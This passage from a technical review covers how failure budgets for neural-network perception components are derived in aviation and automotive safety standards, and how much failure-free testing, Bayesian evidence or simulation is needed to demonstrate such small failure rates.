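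Within each situation, Herd and colleagues still treat the outcomes as interchangeable trials with a roughly constant failure probability. Twelve images of the same faded sign do not fit that description. For the runway system, a trial should therefore be a whole encounter, in which the system either confirms the sign or misses it.

The choice of trial also affects the runway detector that Durand and colleagues describe. They gave it level C and a budget of 10⁻⁴ per approach. In an illustrative run, which they stopped early on purpose, they estimated its failure probability at 5.8×10⁻³, or 58 times the budget. They then listed what an applicant could do:

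- use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performed well enough to meet the budget;
- tell the developers what the failures had in common, without giving them the failed test cases, so that they could improve the network without fitting it to the test;
- check the simulator against images from real flights at the points that mattered most.

The estimate comes from testing the detector at individual positions, each with a distance and angle of descent, but an aircraft passes through many positions during one approach. To compare the estimate with a per-approach budget, the engineers would also need to know which combinations of failed positions count as a failed approach, much as Pai's rule defines how many missed images count as a missed sign.

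### What the allocation leaves out

The budget of 2×10⁻⁴ covers any malfunction of the learned component, but Pai allocates all of it to missed signs. False alarms should also have a share, and Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without one. If half the budget went to false alarms, the limiting miss rate per image would drop from 0.124 to about 0.111. The chosen requirement of 0.1 would still be below that limit, but with much less room for uncertainty in the test.

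False alarms might be harder to control than missed signs because the system has many more chances to produce one. If an aircraft taxis for ten minutes and its camera supplies ten images a second, the system processes 6,000 images, or 500 separate groups of 12, but encounters a no-entry sign only twice. To keep the probability of a false alarm below 2×10⁻⁴ over the whole taxi, it could raise one in at most about 4 of every 10 million groups. Pai's example avoids this problem by assuming that nothing else in view looks like a no-entry sign.

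Pai also assumes that the camera works and stays properly mounted and calibrated, and that the images reach the network undamaged and in the right order. The calculation does not cover robustness, the network's ability to cope with disturbed or abnormal images. Pai proposes to include it later by dividing the network's limit of 0.124 between disturbed images and ordinary images that the network has not seen before. Developers would then need to know how often disturbed images occur, and those images could easily come in unbroken runs, as they would from a dirty lens.

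The warning has a lenient target because pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, but glare or snow can hide a sign from the pilot and the camera at the same time. The warning is then least reliable when pilots most need it. If such cases are common, the minor rating may be wrong, and calculating the network's miss rate more accurately would not correct it.

Pai's method applies only to networks that give a yes-or-no answer. Many aviation networks instead produce a number, such as a distance or a change of course, and are nearly always wrong by some amount. For these networks, Dalla Corte (2026) counts how often the error exceeds a set threshold in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division. The thesis applies this "exceedance rate" to a system that helps a helicopter line up with a runway, but leaves converting the rate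 into a probability of failure per flight hour to future work.

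## From a road-accident target to a perception requirement

Pai could start from aviation's table of permitted probabilities for each failure class, but car makers have no such table for perception errors. The hourly targets in ISO 26262 apply to hardware that breaks, but a car can miss a pedestrian in low sun while every part is working. Engineers have to start from a tolerable rate of road deaths and derive from it how often the network may make such an error.

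### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a function is inadequate even though nothing in it has broken. The absence of unreasonable risk from these hazards is called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The function's specification may be incomplete, or its technology may be too limited. A "triggering condition", such as low sun, then combines with this weakness to make the car behave dangerously.

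The manufacturer first sets an acceptance criterion, for example a maximum rate of harm. It then derives a validation target, a test result that would show the car meets the criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard's own example, an emergency braking system that may brake for an object that isn't there. The system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres a year and cause 300,000 such collisions. The limit A is then one needless braking per 2 million kilometres, or 5×10⁻⁷ per kilometre.

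If needless braking events are independent and occur at a constant average rate, the distance the car must cover without one is

τ = −ln(α) ÷ A

where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is worse than the limit. For α = 0.05, the distance is about 6 million kilometres.

Most needless braking hurts nobody, so an annex to the standard lets developers work back from the harm to the behaviour that causes it:

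A = R × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)

R is the permitted rate of the behaviour itself. Suppose another car is following closely in one case out of ten, its driver fails to stop in half of those cases, and every collision counts as severe enough. R is then 10⁻⁵ per kilometre, and although the car being tested has not changed, the test distance falls to 300,000 kilometres.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, find three faults in this formula. First, each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain, not only on the previous step. Second, several behaviours can cause the same harm, and the limit has to cover all of them. For example, ice sliding off a lorry's roof may hit a car that was following too closely because it could not see the ice, or one that swerved badly as the ice fell. Third,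 the formula treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they partly depend on the car. A car that takes motorways more often will spend more time behind lorries.

Putze and colleagues also point out that ISO 21448 does not require anyone to quantify risk, so a manufacturer can use a qualitative criterion throughout. But beyond meeting the acceptance criterion, the manufacturer must know of no scenario that puts particular road users at unreasonable risk, a condition that a failure budget alone does not impose. A network that misses every pedestrian with an umbrella could stay within its average failure budget and still violate this condition.

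A perception component may need a requirement under ISO 21448 even if ISO 26262 gives it no integrity level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Its perception software might wrongly judge a road suitable. Under ISO 26262, this error called only for ordinary quality management, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the analysis found that the same error could cause severe injuries that the driver could not always prevent, so the remaining risk needed an acceptance criterion.

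### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO 21448 mentions performance targets for single elements, such as a sensor, but Patel and Jung note that it never defines the term. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers components in more detail. It adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions in AI systems and ISO 21448 to address their inadequate performance. Developers use it to turn vehicle requirements into requirements for the AI system, its training data and its tests. It has sections on the role of quantitative targets and on choosing metrics and thresholds.

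ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply numerical targets. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for the document to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. Each project has to build its own safety argument. Hazard analysis is also outside the document's scope, so the vehicle's designers have to provide the top-level risk figure. A car maker can set a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector under ISO/PAS 8800, but must justify both the rate and the choice of metric.

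According to Patel and Jung, if an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs, the document also requires its developers to identify the restriction and tell the team responsible for the larger system. That team might then keep the car off the road in heavy rain.

### Choosing the top figure

ISO 21448 lists several ways to justify an acceptance criterion. One requires a new system to be at least as safe as the system it replaces. Another, positive risk balance, requires it to prevent more harm than it causes. Both lead to the popular demand that automated cars be better than human drivers, but neither specifies which drivers.

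The choice of which drivers to compare against can change the figure considerably. If drunk and reckless drivers account for 2 percent of driving hours and 40 percent of deaths, the death rate per hour for everyone else is only about 61 percent of the average. A car could therefore be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than a sober, careful one.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, has the best-known figure. It requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art, where available. A note gives "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, which "could be considered" when automated vehicles enter the market. That is one death in 10 million hours, or in 500 million kilometres at an average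 of 50 kilometres an hour. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

The figure is therefore not a legal limit. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the European Commission's research centre, call it only one example of how to use accident data. It comes from EU-wide totals for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, which do not separate out careful drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest comparing a robotaxi with taxis and a driverless shuttle with buses, and note that manufacturers may want a stricter figure because the public is less tolerant of crashes by automated vehicles.

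The note is still in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the rules in March 2026 and added requirements for automated valet parking. A car that parks itself may not exceed 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. This requirement is simple to state for a slow car that can stop almost at once, but it gives engineers no rate to divide among components.

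Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, assessors must be competent in ISO 21448, according to Putze and colleagues. Under that standard, the manufacturer has to justify an acceptance criterion. The UN has since approved a first global technical regulation for automated driving systems generally, as China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported in June. China released a mandatory national safety standard in August, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

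### Budgets for types of incident

In *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (2020), Warg and colleagues proposed an intermediate step between a limit on deaths and a limit on missed pedestrians. They argue that the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 suits automated cars badly because it requires analysts to consider the situations in which a failure could occur, and an automated car meets too many to list. The car's own decisions, such as slowing down near a school, also affect how often it meets those situations.

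They would instead begin with classes of consequence, such as death or serious injury, and set a maximum frequency for each. Engineers then define types of incident that together cover everything that could go wrong, for example a collision with a pedestrian within a certain range of speeds. Each type gets its own permitted frequency, which becomes a safety goal. The frequencies have to satisfy

Σ fᵢ × sᵢⱼ ≤ Lⱼ

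for every class of consequence j. Here fᵢ is the permitted frequency of incident type i, sᵢⱼ is the share of those incidents that lead to consequence j, and Lⱼ is the limit for that consequence.

The invented figures below use limits of 10⁻⁷ deaths and 10⁻⁶ serious injuries an hour.

| Incident | Permitted per hour | Share fatal | Deaths per hour | Share with serious injury | Serious injuries per hour |
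|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian below 20 km/h | 2×10⁻⁶ | 0.5% | 1×10⁻⁸ | 10% | 2×10⁻⁷ |
| Hits a pedestrian at 20 km/h or more | 2×10⁻⁷ | 10% | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50% | 1×10⁻⁷ |
| Hits another vehicle | 2×10⁻⁶ | 3% | 6×10⁻⁸ | 20% | 4×10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | | 9×10⁻⁸ | | 7×10⁻⁷ |

Both totals are below their limits, which leaves some margin for other incidents. The method also shows who bears the risk. If the only limit were on total deaths, a company could meet it by protecting passengers very well and pedestrians badly. To do that under this method, it would have to state and justify a high permitted frequency of hitting pedestrians.

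The incident types do not depend on what went wrong inside the car. A car may hit a pedestrian because its network missed them, it predicted their path wrongly or its brakes failed. To get a requirement for the network, engineers still have to divide the frequency of each incident type among its causes.

### The permitted probability of missing a pedestrian

Suppose a company adopts the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour and gives a tenth of it, 10⁻⁸, to pedestrians whom the car strikes after failing to detect them. The car has two critical encounters an hour, in which it will hit a pedestrian unless it reacts. If it misses the pedestrian, the chance of a death is 1 percent, since most people jump aside or survive. The permitted probability of a miss is

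10⁻⁸ ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 5×10⁻⁷

or one in 2 million critical encounters. This is the same kind of calculation as the runway allocation, but none of its three inputs comes from a standard. The table shows what happens when they change.

| Inputs | Permitted miss probability per encounter |
|---|---|
| As above | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| 30% of the budget instead of 10% | 1.5×10⁻⁶ |
| 20 encounters an hour | 5×10⁻⁸ |
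| 10% of misses kill | 5×10⁻⁸ |
| 20 encounters an hour, and 10% of misses kill | 5×10⁻⁹ |
| One encounter in 50 hours | 5×10⁻⁵ |
| One encounter in 50 hours, and 50% of misses kill | 1×10⁻⁶ |

The strictest and most lenient results differ by a factor of 10,000, although the limit on deaths is the same in every row. The most lenient result is misleading because a car that rarely meets pedestrians is probably on a motorway, where a collision is far more likely to kill. The last row accounts for this, and its result is only twice the original figure.

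The inputs can also depend on each other within a single city. The 1 percent is an average over all critical encounters, but a network may miss people mostly at night on faster roads. If collisions in those conditions are ten times as likely to kill, the same number of misses could cause nearly ten times as many deaths. This is the first fault that Putze and colleagues found in the annex's formula. Engineers need the probability of death given that the network has missed someone, and they cannot get it from general accident statistics.

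The number of critical encounters also depends on the car's behaviour. A car that slows down beside parked vans has more time to stop if somebody steps out, so fewer encounters become critical. The permitted miss rate for its network can therefore be higher than for the same network in a car that doesn't slow down. A supplier who sells one detector to two car makers may therefore receive two different requirements.

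ISO 21448 allows engineers to measure the encounter rate and the miss probability separately. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the uncertainties in the two measurements add up. If engineers are 97.5 percent confident that there are at most two critical encounters an hour, and 97.5 percent confident that the miss probability is within its limit, they can be at least 95 percent confident that the product, the hourly rate of missed encounters, is within its limit. They can estimate the encounter rate from ordinary recorded driving, but they need far more evidence to show that misses are as rare as one in 2 million.

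As in the runway example, a limit on misses needs to be paired with a limit on false detections. Patel and Jung tested the opposite case, with a limit on the share of false detections and no limit on misses. Their software discarded any detection of a car whose uncertainty was above a cut-off. Some cut-offs carried over from one set of conditions to another, such as from clear weather to rain, kept false detections within the limit. But those cut-offs also discarded most of the correct detections, so the path-planning software would not have known about most of the cars the detector had found.

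### One failure in 10,000 hours

A new international project would make this kind of split an explicit part of automotive AI safety. China Radio International's *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) reported on 8 September that China's standards administration had approved the start of the work. Experts from China and the United States jointly lead the project, and experts from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere are also involved. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, said that the failure rate for automated driving must not exceed one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would then have to divide that figure among AI subsystems in different scenarios.

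Suppose perception gets half of the 10⁻⁴ per hour, and a fifth of that half goes to junctions at night. The perception system may then fail there 10⁻⁵ times per hour of total driving. If the car spends 5 percent of its time at such junctions, the permitted rate while it is there is

10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.05 = 2×10⁻⁴ per hour

Splitting by scenario improves on a single average, but it makes the budget depend on how much time the car spends in each scenario, which may change when the operator moves the car to another city.

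Li did not define an incident, so the figure is hard to interpret. The rate would be a thousand times the EU's indicative figure if every incident were fatal, and would match it if only one in a thousand were. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have about one incident daily, which might be tolerable if the incidents were unnecessary stops but not if they were collisions. As a rate of dangerous failures, 10⁻⁴ per hour would be ten times too high even for SIL 1.

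The announcement gave no project number, so the official record is hard to identify. The ISO working group on AI safety in road vehicles began two technical reports on 2 June 2026. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* lists one as ISO/AWI TR 25026, and its title matches Li's description best. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists the other as TR 25016. But ISO technical reports contain information, not requirements, and Li described a standard with measurable limits. A planned series of full standards, beginning with ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, numbered 8800-1, would fit that better. Until a draft appears under one of these numbers, the 10,000 hours are a researcher's stated aim, not an agreed international requirement.

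### Driving networks with no perception part

All these splits require the car to have a perception system whose misses can be counted. An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data directly into steering, braking and acceleration. It may never produce a list of pedestrians, so if the car hits one, it is hard to tell whether the network failed to detect the person or detected them and chose the wrong manoeuvre.

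In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues propose a reliability measure for pedestrian detection that combines missed people, false detections and position errors, with most weight on missed people. They restrict it to cars with separate stages for perception, planning and control, because measurable criteria are much harder to write and check for an end-to-end network. They also report the opposing view of the chip maker Nvidia, which has built an end-to-end network and believes that hand-designed interfaces limit performance by restricting the information that passes between stages.

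Developers can train an end-to-end network to display the pedestrians it detects as an additional output. Counting errors in that output would not establish how often the car fails to avoid pedestrians, because the network's steering might not depend on it. The car could hit a pedestrian who was displayed or avoid one who was not.

The alternative is to judge only what the whole vehicle does. The Uber accident in Arizona supports this approach, because the car had detected the woman it hit, and a limit on missed detections would not have revealed the problem. Such a limit could also keep a safe car off the road if most of the car's missed detections were harmless.

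Ciuffo and colleagues describe a way to estimate how the whole vehicle will perform before release. Developers replay complete recorded trips in simulation with the new software in control, then count the collisions and assess their severity. This also works for end-to-end networks, but the recorded pedestrians cannot react if the new software drives differently. Under the same guidance, manufacturers can divide the acceptance criterion into parts and validate each one separately, provided the design allows harm only when several largely independent weaknesses coincide. A single network cannot meet that requirement by itself.

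Judging safety only by total deaths has its own drawbacks. Fatal crashes are so rare that a company would have to drive an impractical distance to measure their rate before release, and crash records from robotaxi fleets become available only after release. The total also doesn't give a camera supplier a requirement to design to.

Warg and colleagues' incident types offer a middle option. Suppose the company sets aside 10 percent of its limit for pedestrians the car fails to detect and another 5 percent for those it detects but handles badly. For an end-to-end network, it can combine these into a single share of 15 percent. With the same two critical encounters an hour and the same 1 percent chance of death, the car can then fail to avoid a pedestrian in at most 7.5×10⁻⁷ of encounters, whatever the reason. The network still has a failure budget, but the company has to test it by the car's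 behaviour towards pedestrians because it can no longer test perception alone.

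## How much evidence a small failure rate needs

The sign detector's budget allows it to miss two signs in 10,000. Suppose its developers test it on 1,000 signs and it finds them all. This is weak evidence that it meets the budget, because a detector that missed one sign in 1,000, five times the budget, would also find them all 37 percent of the time.

### The rule of three

If a network fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a network at or above the limit to have at most a 5 percent chance of doing so:

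(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same rule works for hours of operation if p is a rate per hour, and for any other repeated trial, including a language model's answers.

| Budget | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence | Equivalent |
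|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁴ per sign | 15,000 encounters | 7,500 average flights |
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 hours | 3.4 years for one unit running non-stop |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 3×10⁸ hours | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3×10⁹ hours | 342,000 years |

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, "95 percent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a run this long without failures would happen at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the network has a 95 percent chance of meeting its budget, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

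Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies the rule to the safety integrity levels for continuous functions and gets 3×10⁵ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3×10⁸ for SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe give the same figure for SIL 4 but ask for 3×10⁶ hours for SIL 1, ten times as many. They seem to have used the strict end of the SIL 1 range, 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the lenient end of the SIL 4 range, 10⁻⁸. A function that only has to reach SIL 1 needs 300,000 hours. Even so, Braband and Schäbe report that such quantities are hard to accumulate, which is why they prefer to analyse the model.

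The test can also reject networks that meet their budget. A detector that misses one sign in 10,000, half the rate its budget allows, has a 22 percent chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a miss. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, it would need a miss rate about 58 times lower than its budget. Developers can plan a longer test that allows a few misses, with about 23,700 encounters for one miss or 31,500 for two. They have to choose the number of allowed misses in advance, because a team that extends the test after each miss will eventually pass some networks it should have rejected.

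### What counts as a trial

Because the arithmetic is simple, people apply it where it doesn't hold. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off an integrity level. In one common case, a client has logs of 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it in a SIL 3 function. That is more than three times the number of hours the rule requires. But an operating system's behaviour depends on what has happened since it started, so its hours are not independent trials. The only plausible trial is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, and the same long sequence of inputs will probably never occur twice.

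The method can still apply to some programs with memory. Ladkin accepts programs that return to a known starting state after each task, and treats everything the program receives between two resets as a single input. The runway-sign system could qualify if its confirmation program clears its record of earlier images before each new sign.

The testers must also notice every failure. This is harder for a perception network than for a shutdown valve, because the system gives no indication when it misses a sign. If the pilot sees the sign and stops anyway, the flight looks like a success. Someone has to review the recordings, or compare them with an airport map, to find the signs that should have triggered a warning.

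Finally, the test conditions have to match the conditions of use, including those that nobody thinks are relevant. Ladkin and Littlewood describe assessors who were told that a program did not depend on satellite positioning at all. They switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Testing with a good satellite signal would not have revealed the problem, however long it went on.

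### The limits described in 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot reach aviation's strictest targets. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for 10¹⁰ hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies side by side would expect to wait 114 years for one failure, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate with any accuracy.

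Butler and Finelli then asked whether developers could save time by repairing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier NASA experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to under 0.001 as its developers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

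Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. At the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th it was 70 times. They also worked out what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a failure-free test of length t₀. The probability of surviving a further time t is

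t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

so there is an even chance of lasting as long again. An observer who wants an even chance of 10⁹ more hours without failure must first see 10⁹ hours without failure. This is a weaker demand than 95 percent confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹, and it is still hopeless.

A good development record is only limited evidence that a company's next system will be reliable enough. If a company's method has produced n reliable enough systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92 percent. Few companies could show even that, since they would first have to prove that all ten earlier systems were reliable enough.

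Neither paper was about neural networks, but both results apply to them because neither depends on how the program works. The difficulty is that a period without failures provides little evidence that the failure rate is very small. Networks often need less evidence than most conventional software because their failure budgets are far larger than 10⁻⁹.

### Test miles and the severity of a crash

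RAND, an American research institute, did the same calculation for cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety* that automated cars would have to drive millions, and perhaps billions, of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of injuries and deaths. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to an account of the RAND work in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

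Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20 percent lower, then by a normal approximation, a test of about 6 billion miles would have only an even chance of showing any improvement. Human drivers would have about 68 deaths over that distance, and the automated cars about 54. Over a shorter distance, chance could easily hide the difference.

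Crashes are much more common than deaths. Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard suggested counting crashes instead, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent many deaths in a driverless car. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016) estimates from RAND's graph that about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, would be enough to show whether the cars crash no more often than human drivers.

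What a robotaxi fleet's record can prove therefore depends on the severity of the event. The table is for a fleet that has driven 100 million miles. The death rate comes from RAND, the crash rate follows from Bishop's estimate, and the rate of serious injuries is invented.

| Event | Expected with human drivers | What the fleet's record could show |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash | About 300 | An improvement of 20% |
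| Crash with a serious injury (one per 5 million miles) | 20 | A reduction by half, but probably not by 20% |
| Death | About 1 | Very little, even with no deaths |

If the robotaxis were as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have a 34 percent chance of driving 100 million miles without killing anyone. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that distance would take 4 million hours. With no deaths in that time, the upper limit on the fleet's death rate would be 7.5×10⁻⁷ per hour, more than seven times the EU's indicative figure.

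Minor crashes can't be used to estimate deaths from automated cars by assuming the same ratio as for human drivers, because the ratio may differ. Human drivers might have one death for every 300 crashes, but an automated car could avoid nearly all low-speed bumps and still fail to see a pedestrian on a fast road at night. Measuring the ratio for automated cars would again require waiting for deaths, or at least serious injuries.

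A fleet's crash record also covers the whole vehicle. It includes crashes that other drivers caused and omits pedestrians whom the network missed but the car did not hit. It can support or undermine the top-level figure from which engineers derived the network's budget, but it doesn't measure the network's own failure rate.

### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have reviewed its design, tested its parts or used a similar system for years. A Bayesian calculation represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution. An assessor might defend the statement "I am 90 percent sure that the miss rate is below 2×10⁻⁵", but not a probability for every possible rate.

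Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the partial statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method considers every prior that fits what the assessor is willing to say and uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, which is well below the limit p. In the worst case, a good network is only just good enough, with a failure probability of exactly ε, and a bad one is only just too bad, with a failure probability slightly above p. Those two are the hardest to tell apart. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the network meets its limit is

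θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the sign detector, p is 2×10⁻⁴. If ε is a tenth of that, the number of failure-free encounters needed for 95 percent confidence depends heavily on θ.

| Confidence before testing that the miss rate is at most 2×10⁻⁵ | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 80% | 8,700 |
| 90% | 4,200 |
| 95% | None |

The basic rule requires 15,000 encounters. An assessor who is 90 percent sure needs almost three quarters fewer, but one who is only 50 percent sure needs slightly more. This is because the Bayesian calculation addresses a more demanding question and uses the worst case for everything the assessor has not specified.

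*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that, with relatively high prior confidence, the method could reduce road testing of automated cars to a feasible amount. This is right for moderate targets, but not for a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. An assessor who was already 90 percent sure of a rate below 10⁻¹⁰ would still need 8.3×10⁸ failure-free hours, or about 95,000 years, to be 95 percent sure that the system meets the limit. Starting at 94 percent would still require about 24,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini had reached much the same conclusion with an ordinary prior. To claim a median of 10⁶ hours before failure after a test of only 1,000 hours, an observer has to believe in the 10⁶ from the start.

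It is not obvious where the prior for a neural network should come from. For conventional software, much of the prior comes from examining the specification and the code, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for most networks. An assessor could cite careful data collection or earlier networks of the same kind, but a figure such as 90 percent would be largely a matter of judgement. Like the basic rule, the formula assumes a constant failure probability and independent trials.

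Earlier versions of the method covered only tests with no failures, which suited nuclear protection systems. The 2019 and 2020 papers on automated cars extend it to tests with failures, since a fleet that drives millions of miles will have crashes.

### Testing small regions of input space

Another way to get more from less is to test the surroundings of each example. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. They make each cell smaller than the distance that separates examples of different classes, so that everything inside it should have the same correct answer. The method then has four steps:

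1. Measure the distance between differently labelled examples and choose the cell size.
2. Estimate from operating data how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
3. Feed the network many slightly altered inputs from each cell and record the share it gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results.

This is the formula for p from the two-city example, with cells in place of individual inputs. It combines the operational profile with the network's robustness to small changes in an input.

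Dong and colleagues demonstrate it on a problem from Siemens Mobility that closely resembles Braband and Schäbe's challenge. The problem has two classes of points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. They estimate a failure probability of 0.489 percent, with an upper bound of 0.490 percent at 97.5 percent confidence.

The same network got 1.8 percent of its ordinary test points wrong, despite that seemingly very tight bound. In a second artificial dataset, where examples were sparse, the gap was wider, with an estimate of 0.83 percent against a test error of 8 percent. Dong and colleagues attribute such gaps to the networks' robustness. A more worrying explanation is that most cells contain no labelled example, so the method treats the network's own majority answer in those cells as correct. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell, the method counts no errors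 there. This could happen in a part of the input space that the developers never sampled, such as pedestrians under umbrellas.

Images are harder still, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For these, Dong and colleagues compress the images to between 8 and 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile in that smaller space, and test only a random sample of cells. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, each cell took 6.7 seconds. They also applied the method to two robots:

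- A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise pipes, barrels and other objects while inspecting them. A fault tree connected a wrong classification to the loss of a safe distance from the object.
- A real wheeled robot had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Training it on deliberately altered images, which usually makes a network more robust, cut its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the assessment suggested that this could make it less reliable overall.

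The second result is a useful warning against treating robustness as a substitute for accuracy. The method relies on seven stated assumptions, including that the dataset represents actual use and that inputs are spread evenly within a cell. Developers can use it to find where a network is fragile, but it is a much less convincing source for the upper bound that a failure budget needs.

### Generalisation bounds

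The generalisation bounds that Kaindl and Kramer recommend need no data beyond the training set. EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean studied such guarantees in a joint project that ended in 2020. Their follow-up, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), adds that the guarantee must still hold after the network is moved from the developers' computers to the aircraft's.

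Whether the guarantee is tight enough to be useful is another matter. In the simplest kind of bound, training chooses one network from N possible ones, and the margin added to the measured error is

√[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) ÷ (2n)]

for n training examples. A modest network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible versions. With a million training images, the margin comes to more than 300 percent, which says nothing about an error rate that cannot exceed 100 percent. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 10¹¹ images. Researchers have much better bounds than this one, but even those remain too loose for large networks.

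Testing a finished network on fresh data avoids the problem, because N is then 1. The choice of formula still matters. Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used for a miss rate of around 10 percent, would require about 37 million error-free trials to establish a limit of 2×10⁻⁴. The rule of three requires only 15,000, because it uses the fact that there were no failures.

The advantage disappears if developers keep reusing the same test. Cima and colleagues warn that a team must carefully control any evaluation of several networks on the test data. If a team ran separate tests on 20 networks that were all just over the limit, each would have a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be 64 percent. A regulator who saw only the successful test could not tell how many others had failed.

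### Simulation

Simulation can produce test hours much faster than road testing. If a company ran 10,000 simulations at once, each at ten times normal speed, it could complete 3×10⁸ hours in about four months. A simulator also tracks where every pedestrian is, so nobody has to search the recordings for misses.

Butler and Finelli had already considered faster testing for conventional software. It helps most when a system receives inputs rarely and each takes little time to check. If an input arrives once a month in service and takes a tenth of a second to test, a system that just meets their 10⁻⁹ target would fail on average once in 16 days of testing. With one input an hour, that would take almost 32 years of testing. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, and most cameras capture images at least that often.

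Simulation gets around this by running many copies, but it introduces an error of its own. The real failure rate can be as high as

failure rate in simulation + rate of dangerous events that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong

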